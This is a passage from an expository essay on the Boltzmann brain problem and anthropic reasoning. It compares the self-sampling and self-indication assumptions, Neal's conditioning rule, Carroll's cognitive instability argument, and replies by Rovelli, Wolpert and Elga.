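P(T) × N_T × f_T : P(T*) × N_T* × f_T*.

But N × f is the number of observers with our evidence, so only that number matters. Neal shows that the choice of reference class then makes no difference, as long as the class contains everyone who could have had our evidence. A wider class raises N and lowers f in the same proportion. In Bostrom's equation, adopting SIA amounts to leaving out the denominator.

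This allows a defense of Boltzmann's hypothesis. In the toy case f_T is 1.4 × 10^(−390) and f_T* is about 1, so the penalty disappears if T has about 7 × 10^389 times as many observers as T*. Boltzmann set no limit on the size of the universe, so a defender can assume it is as large as necessary.

Only the universe's size helps Boltzmann, however. Suppose the two universes are equally large, and that on T a region of size 10 forms at a given place with probability e^(−1000). T then has only 10e^(−1000), or about 5 × 10^(−434), times as many observers like us as T*, so Boltzmann's hypothesis does worse under SIA than under SSA. To have as many such observers, his universe would have to be about 2 × 10^433 times as large as its rival, or last correspondingly longer.

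Bostrom rejects SIA because of a thought experiment he calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Neal's version, physicists have two equally plausible theories, one on which the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species and one on which it contains about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first is a trillion times more likely. He would keep believing this despite almost any contrary experiment, since there is surely more than one chance in a trillion that the experimenters made a mistake. Bostrom adds that if we gave any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers, SIA would raise that probability to 100%. Dorr and Arntzenius object that, if the universe is finite, SIA would make us confident that the average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems, even though we have never met anyone from another solar system.

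Neal thinks the thought experiment does not distinguish two cases. He defends the philosopher's answer when the theories differ in how densely observers are spread through a universe of a given size. If they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks we can draw no clear conclusion. Boltzmann's hypothesis comes out less probable than its rival when the sizes are equal, and can come out more probable only if his universe is far larger, so Neal's defence of the philosopher does not help Boltzmann.

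### Neal's rule without a reference class

Neal proposes replacing both SSA and SIA with full non-indexical conditioning. In this method, you work out how probable each theory makes it that someone with exactly your memories exists, without using the fact that you are that person.

He illustrates this with an experimenter who recruits between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely, and has each of them flip a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that somebody got this sequence, a group of 20 becomes about seven times as probable as a group of one. But you also know that the person who got it has your age, hair colour and opinions. If each recruit has a tiny probability ε of matching that description, the probability that one of n recruits matches it and gets your sequence is about nε/8. A group of 20 is then 20 times as probable as a group of one,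 the same ratio that SIA and SSA together give. The results agree because the probability that a very unlikely event happens at least once is nearly the same as the expected number of times it happens.

The agreement ends in a universe big enough to make a second person with your memories likely. The probability that someone has those memories cannot exceed one, however many such people there are. Neal's rule then gives the same result as the narrowest reference class, and the evidence favors neither T nor T*. When Neal discusses freak observers, he avoids this result by considering only universes that are unlikely to contain duplicates. That restriction excludes Boltzmann's universe, because if it is large enough to produce a region like ours by chance, much smaller fluctuations will have produced your exact memories many times over.

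So Neal's method does not show that Boltzmann was right or wrong. Dorr and Arntzenius find it "patently unreasonable" to ignore the possibility of such large populations. They object that if we do not ignore it, rules like Neal's favour theories with enormous populations, because these are more likely to contain someone with our memories, and then leave us with no evidence to choose among those theories.

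### Whether jovians count

Hartle and Srednicki complain that SSA would let us rule out intelligent life on Jupiter without looking. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that this depends on what the theories being compared imply about the rest of the universe. If both imply enormous numbers of observers elsewhere, a population on Jupiter makes almost no difference to the fraction of observers who are like us.

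Dorr and Arntzenius also doubt the intuition behind the example. Suppose that on one theory nearly all intelligent life resembles us, while on another, creatures whose DNA uses three or more base pairs outnumber creatures like us by 10,000 to 1. If we had known of both theories before anyone examined our DNA, finding two base pairs would clearly have favoured the first. Now suppose the majority on the second theory instead differ from us by having six toes on each foot. We have always known how many toes we have, but the order in which we learn things should not affect what we conclude from them. Dorr and Arntzenius then replace the six-toed people with intelligent lizards, and see no point at which the reasoning stops working, unless the lizards' minds are so unlike ours that it is unclear whether they count as observers.

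Someone who still agrees with Hartle and Srednicki can exclude every jovian from the reference class, but that doesn't save Boltzmann's hypothesis. The argument against it relies on humans much like us who see slightly less order around them.

### If there are infinitely many observers

All these calculations keep Bostrom's assumption that the number of observers is finite. He sets the infinite case aside in a footnote to chapter 11. But Boltzmann's universe may well be infinite. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that even in a universe of finite size, a finite number of particles colliding forever will produce every possible observation infinitely many times.

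In that case there are infinitely many observers in large ordered regions and infinitely many in small ones, and neither infinity is greater than the other. We could list them by alternating between large and small regions, so that half the observers in any long stretch of the list live in large regions. We could also list the same observers with a million from small regions for every one from a large region. Without a rule for the order in which to count them, it makes no sense to say that most observers live in small regions. The Observation Equation fails too, because its denominator is infinite.

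Bostrom suggests counting only the observer-moments within some distance r of our own, then taking the limit of the fraction as r goes to infinity. This works well for Boltzmann's universe because a universe at equilibrium is on average the same everywhere, so the fraction converges. In the toy case, the ratio of size 10 to size 1 is again 10e^(−900).

He shows that the method fails in other worlds. In one, a single observer sees *a* for one day, *b* for two days, *a* for four, *b* for eight, and so on forever. The share of days spent seeing *a* keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so it has no limit. Dorr and Arntzenius ask why a limit of this kind would be the right way to compare infinite sets, and how to extend it to relativistic spacetimes that may be infinite in both space and time.

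Boltzmann's universe looks the same on average at all times and in all places, so the choice of rule may matter less for his hypothesis than for its rivals. *Cosmological Measures without Volume Weighting* (2008) proposes averaging observations over the volume of space, but leaves open how to combine the averages from different times if the universe lasts forever. In a universe that starts out orderly and then runs down, almost all the observers in an average over space at an early date would be ordinary. If fluctuations keep producing observers after that, an average over all of time could consist almost entirely of freak ones.

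## From small ordered regions to Boltzmann brains

If small ordered regions vastly outnumber large ones, most observers should live in the smallest kind of region that can hold them. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom points out that the smallest fluctuation that produces observer-moments like ours is no larger than a human brain, since a brain can have them. It needs no body, planet or star. Physicists call such a minimal freak observer a Boltzmann brain. It has experiences and apparent memories, but no past that matches them.

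### How brains entered cosmology

Carroll explains that for most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no reason to count such brains. They expected the universe either to collapse long before a brain could form or to thin out until nothing was left to make one from. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy, the cosmological constant. Such a universe ends up as nearly empty de Sitter space, in which every observer is surrounded by a horizon that no signal can cross from outside. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that this horizon gives off faint heat radiation, as a black hole does. The distant future would therefore resemble Boltzmann's universe, with a fixed temperature and no end.

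Carroll credits Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind with seeing the problem in 2002. They treated everything inside the horizon as a closed system with a finite number of independent states, about e^(10^122). Like the gas in Zermelo's objection, such a system keeps returning close to its earlier states, and also fluctuates into every other kind of order. They argued that if this description is right, the standard cosmological model is unacceptable.

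Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo made the connection with brains in 2004, building on a discussion by John Barrow and Frank Tipler. As Patel and Lineweaver summarise their reasoning, order is scarce in a universe at equilibrium, so we should expect observers to form with as little order as possible. They would form directly by chance, without evolution.

### How often a brain would form

Carroll estimates the rate by treating the distant future as a gas of photons and gravitons, the particles of light and gravity, at a temperature of about 10^(−33) electronvolts. Each particle has about that much energy, and the entropy of the gas is roughly the number of particles. Making a brain uses the energy of many of these particles, so the entropy drops by roughly the number used. Carroll assumes that a working brain contains at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which is about a gram of matter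 and has an energy of about 6 × 10^32 electronvolts. Dividing this energy by the temperature gives an entropy drop of about 10^66 in units of k, and so a rate of about e^(−10^66).

It hardly matters whether this rate is per second or per age of the universe, because the universe is about 10^18 seconds old and a factor of 10^18 changes the exponent by only about 41. The expected number of brains in the observable universe since the Big Bang is practically zero. If the same volume lasted for e^(10^122) seconds, it would produce about e^(10^122) brains, because subtracting 10^66 from 10^122 makes almost no difference. Carroll estimates that there are at most 10^124 ordinary observers, even allowing for huge numbers of simulated ones.

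In *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, Page (2007) assumes a one-kilogram brain and gets a rate of e^(−10^69). He also considers "brief brains", quantum fluctuations of empty space that last just long enough for one conscious perception. The brain's matter has to separate from an equal amount of antimatter by about 30 centimetres, which happens at a rate of about e^(−10^42). At either rate, these brains would eventually outnumber ordinary observers if the universe expanded for ever.

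Physicists disagree about whether modern cosmology predicts these brains. Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack argue that empty de Sitter space settles into a quantum state that never changes, so no brain could form in it. This argument fails if the number of independent states is finite, as Dyson, Kleban and Susskind supposed. Empty space might also decay into another form before brains have time to appear. Neither possibility helps Boltzmann's hypothesis, which assumes a universe that keeps fluctuating.

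Patel and Lineweaver mention the possibility that natural selection is much better than chance at producing observers. It is, but only on a planet that is already far from equilibrium. The earth is about 6 × 10^24 times as heavy as a one-kilogram brain, so by Page's method an earth, even without a sun, requires an entropy drop of about 10^94, compared with 10^69 for the brain. A fluctuation from equilibrium is therefore far more likely to produce a brain directly than to produce a planet where one could evolve.

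### Rejecting the theory or doubting ourselves

People often confuse Bostrom's argument with the argument that we are probably Boltzmann brains. Bostrom takes our large ordered surroundings as given and infers that the fluctuation theory is probably false. The other argument assumes a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains, and takes only our present experience as given.

The second argument could undermine the first because a universe that produces every kind of brain produces some with exactly our experiences, including the memory of looking through a telescope. If Boltzmann's theory T is true, nearly everyone who seems to see a large ordered region is in a tiny one. A follower of Boltzmann can therefore object that we have only had experiences as if we had observed a large region.

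Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that our evidence includes facts about the things around us. On this view, someone who has used tables and telephones has evidence that a newly formed brain lacks, even if their experiences feel exactly the same. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, objects that chance also produces whole people and whole solar systems, and that people there use tables just as we do. Their evidence would show that they are not lone brains, but it would not establish whether the distant galaxies they seem to see exist, and Bostrom's argument in its original form depends on those galaxies existing.

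### Why most brains would have disordered experiences

Bostrom's argument does not have to assume that the galaxies exist, because random processes do not favour brains whose experiences make sense. If you made lumps of matter at random until one was conscious, he writes in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, its state would most likely be "some totally weird psychedelic one". He expects freak observers to be spread roughly evenly over all possible states of knowledge of a given complexity. The argument then needs only the undisputed evidence that we have orderly experiences, as if we were observing a large region. Hardly any brain formed at random would have such experiences.

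Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no details describe an experience completely, and only 2^100 of the 2^1000 combinations are perceptions of an orderly world. If T is true, nearly all observers are brains spread evenly over all the combinations, so the probability of our experience is about 2^(−1000). If the rival theory T* is true and ordinary observers are spread evenly over the orderly combinations, the probability is 2^(−100). Our experience therefore favours T* by a factor of 2^900, or about 10^271.

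By the same numbers, T would still give us reason to doubt that we are ordinary observers. Suppose that on T there are K brains for every ordinary observer. Among observers with our experience, the ratio of brains to ordinary observers is then K × 2^(−900). Comparing Ćirković's estimate for a fluctuation like our universe with Carroll's for a brain gives a K of roughly e^(10^121), so nearly everyone with our experience would be a brain. But T also implies that our experience is extremely improbable, which gives us a reason to reject T rather than conclude that we are brains.

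Page makes the same argument and adds that each further detail in what we observe is more evidence against such theories. Few Boltzmann brains have coherent visual images, fewer seem to remember how galaxies cluster, and fewer still seem to remember the particular pattern that astronomers report.

Nobody knows which states of a brain are conscious, so the even spread is an assumption. It could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If only one disordered state in a trillion were conscious, the factor in favour of T* would still be about 10^259.

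Leaving infinite cases aside, Bostrom believed that freak observers are a tiny minority in our universe, because there are countless civilisations for every observer that emerges from a black hole. On Page's estimates, freak observers would be the majority in a universe that expanded for ever, so our orderly experience would also count against the standard cosmological model if we assumed that the model held for all time.

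### Fluctuated observers who are just like us

For Carroll, the hard case is the fluctuated observer whose body and immediate surroundings are identical to an ordinary observer's. He imagines a scientist who says she is obviously not a brain, since she has arms and legs and is sitting in an office. Her colleague replies that people in offices also fluctuate into existence, with nothing but equilibrium outside. She points to the cosmic background radiation, but the radiation entering her telescope could be a local fluctuation. She then applies Feynman's test by looking again a moment later, and the radiation is still there. Her colleague answers that nearly all observers who remember looking twice came into existence with that memory.

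This weakens Feynman's test, which works only if you make the prediction before you look, because a fluctuated observer may have a false memory of doing so. But the possibility of false memories does not answer Bostrom's argument. Very few brains have a memory of two successful observations, so having one is still improbable if T is true. Carroll sets this aside because he compares us only with observers who have our data. He does so partly to avoid the conclusion that there is no intelligent life on Jupiter. With a reference class that narrow, our data cannot count against T.

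### Cognitive instability

Carroll therefore rejects such theories for a different reason. If we believe a theory that implies nearly all observers with our data are fluctuations, we have to conclude that our memories of experiments, our textbooks and even our grasp of the theory's predictions are probably accidents. But these were our reasons for believing the theory. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. It might be true, but nobody could justifiably believe it. He recommends giving it a prior probability of zero or very close to zero.

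Self-sampling counts against T because T gives our observations a low likelihood, which a sufficiently high prior could in principle outweigh. Carroll changes the prior itself, so in his view our observations don't count against the theory, and if its prior is exactly zero, no observation could raise its probability.

Maggiani reports two objections to this rule. Matthew Kotzen points out that a theory can undermine its own evidence without being improbable. If conspirators controlled everything you learned, including everything about the conspiracy, you could never have good evidence of it, but the idea might still deserve more than a negligible probability. In a 2024 draft, Adam Elga imagines a machine that will create a huge number of deceived, simulated observers if a nuclear war starts. Carroll's rule assigns almost no probability to worlds where deceived observers are the majority.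 Unless something mysteriously stopped us from building the machine, we could therefore be confident that there would be no nuclear war just because we had built it.

### An argument that contradicts itself

In *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, Rovelli and Wolpert (2024) criticise the reasoning that leads people to think they are Boltzmann brains. This reasoning starts from only the laws of mechanics and our present data and concludes, by the argument von Weizsäcker described, that our memories are most probably false.

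Rovelli and Wolpert argue that we can know the laws of physics only if we trust our records of the past. A law relates the states of things at different times, so data from a single moment cannot establish one. We also need records of past experiments, and we have to assume that they are reliable. That assumption rules out our being Boltzmann brains, whose records are false. Without it, we have no reason to believe the laws, and so no reason to expect fluctuations. They compare the standard argument to convicting a man on the evidence of one security video while ignoring a second that clears him.

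Bostrom's argument does not have this flaw. He supposes that T and its laws are true only to find out what T predicts, which does not require having learned the laws from reliable records. Rovelli and Wolpert's criticism also supports treating the large ordered region as something we have observed, because anyone who trusts experimental records enough to believe in mechanics has little reason to distrust astronomers' records.

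They do not claim to have shown that we are not Boltzmann brains. If a fluctuation reached its lowest entropy 500 years ago, all our records since then would be reliable, and their objection would not apply.

### Memory and the second law

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) develop this variant in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*. They describe the universe's entropy as a Markov process, a random process whose future depends on its past only through its present state. The process is the same in both directions of time, and it does not determine when we should take the entropy as known. If we fix only today's low entropy, we get the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains. Fixing only the low entropy at the Big Bang instead gives the past hypothesis, which formally differs only in the date at which the entropy is fixed.

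Wolpert and colleagues think that we should fix every value we have good reason to believe, which means both of these. Write a for the entropy at the Big Bang, b for the entropy now and c for a possible value at some time t in between. Then

P(S_t = c | S_bang = a, S_now = b) = P(S_bang = a | S_t = c) × P(S_t = c | S_now = b) / P(S_bang = a | S_now = b).

A value of c is probable only if it is consistent with both ends. For some values of a and b, this rules out the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains. For others, it implies that entropy was slightly higher in the very recent past than it is now, but lower further back.

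The evidence for low entropy at the Big Bang depends on records, and records depend on the second law. We infer from footprints on a beach that someone walked there because we assume that the sand was smooth before and that smooth sand does not form footprints by itself. Every kind of record that Wolpert and colleagues consider depends on rising entropy in this way. They conclude that we can establish the second law only by assuming it, or by assuming that our records are reliable. The same problem applies to Bostrom's rival theory, insofar as the case for an orderly early universe comes from cosmological data.

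They also conclude that cognitive instability has no bearing on whether we are Boltzmann brains. It shows only that one argument for the hypothesis starts from inconsistent assumptions. In their example, we live in a fluctuation whose entropy was lowest in the year 1000, so we have a thousand years of accurate records, including those of every experiment in modern physics. People in such a fluctuation could have good reasons to believe the physics that predicts fluctuations.

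Boltzmann's hypothesis is of this kind, since the inhabitants of one of his galaxy-sized worlds could keep reliable records for most of its existence. If we assume that we live in such a region, Carroll's objection no longer applies. That leaves Bostrom's objection that hardly any observers would live there.

Wolpert and colleagues suggest that before astronomers had evidence of the Big Bang, scientists who understood all this should arguably have concluded that they were Boltzmann brains, "absent other arguments". One such argument, the argument from disordered experience, requires no astronomy, and Boltzmann could already have noticed in 1895 that his experiences were orderly.

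### Whether the instability is real

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that there is no instability. In one example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, then read on the label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate the text on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you seem to lose your reason for believing it, but if you don't, you seem to have no reason to distrust your eyes.

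Elga resolves this by asking how likely you were to see those words on each hypothesis. Suppose you were certain beforehand that you would see an aspirin label unless you had taken Labelscramble. Then seeing the words proves that you took it. This inference relies on what you knew beforehand and does not require your eyes to be working now.

In another version, Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, while a labelling mistake would put the name of a real drug on the bottle. With 27 possible characters, the chance of hallucinating the exact text of a Labelscramble label is about 10^(−143). If there are 10,000 real drugs, the chance of a labelling mistake producing that label is 10^(−4). Seeing a readable Labelscramble label is therefore overwhelming evidence that you haven't taken the drug.

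Boltzmann brains may be like this second version. Elga compares the hypothesis that you are an ordinary human in a universe too small to contain Boltzmann brains with the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain in a large universe. If you are a human in a small universe, you are unlikely to have evidence that it is large. But Boltzmann brains may have such a wide range of experiences that you are far less likely to have your particular evidence if you are one of them. In that case you should conclude that the universe is small and contains no Boltzmann brains.

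This is essentially Bostrom's point about disordered experience, though Elga credits more recent work by Page and by Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield. He notes that his model assumes a rule in the spirit of SSA, so it is not independent support for Bostrom. It does show that someone who reasons as Bostrom does would not need Carroll's special prior. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue that physical theories cannot always tell an observer what to expect to see, and give Boltzmann brains as an example. If so, some rule like SSA has to come from outside physics, as Bostrom's does.

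Elga's conclusion is awkward for cosmologists, who would have to infer that the universe is small from data that seem to show it is large. Avni (2023), in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, thinks the puzzle should not lead them to change their methods. Maggiani proposes that we trust the standard cosmological model only within limits, as engineers treat a solid as continuous although it consists of atoms. The model would then describe the universe we observe, but not what happens over the immense times that brains take to form. Boltzmann could not restrict his hypothesis in this way, because a fluctuation as large as our world takes far longer to appear than a brain does.
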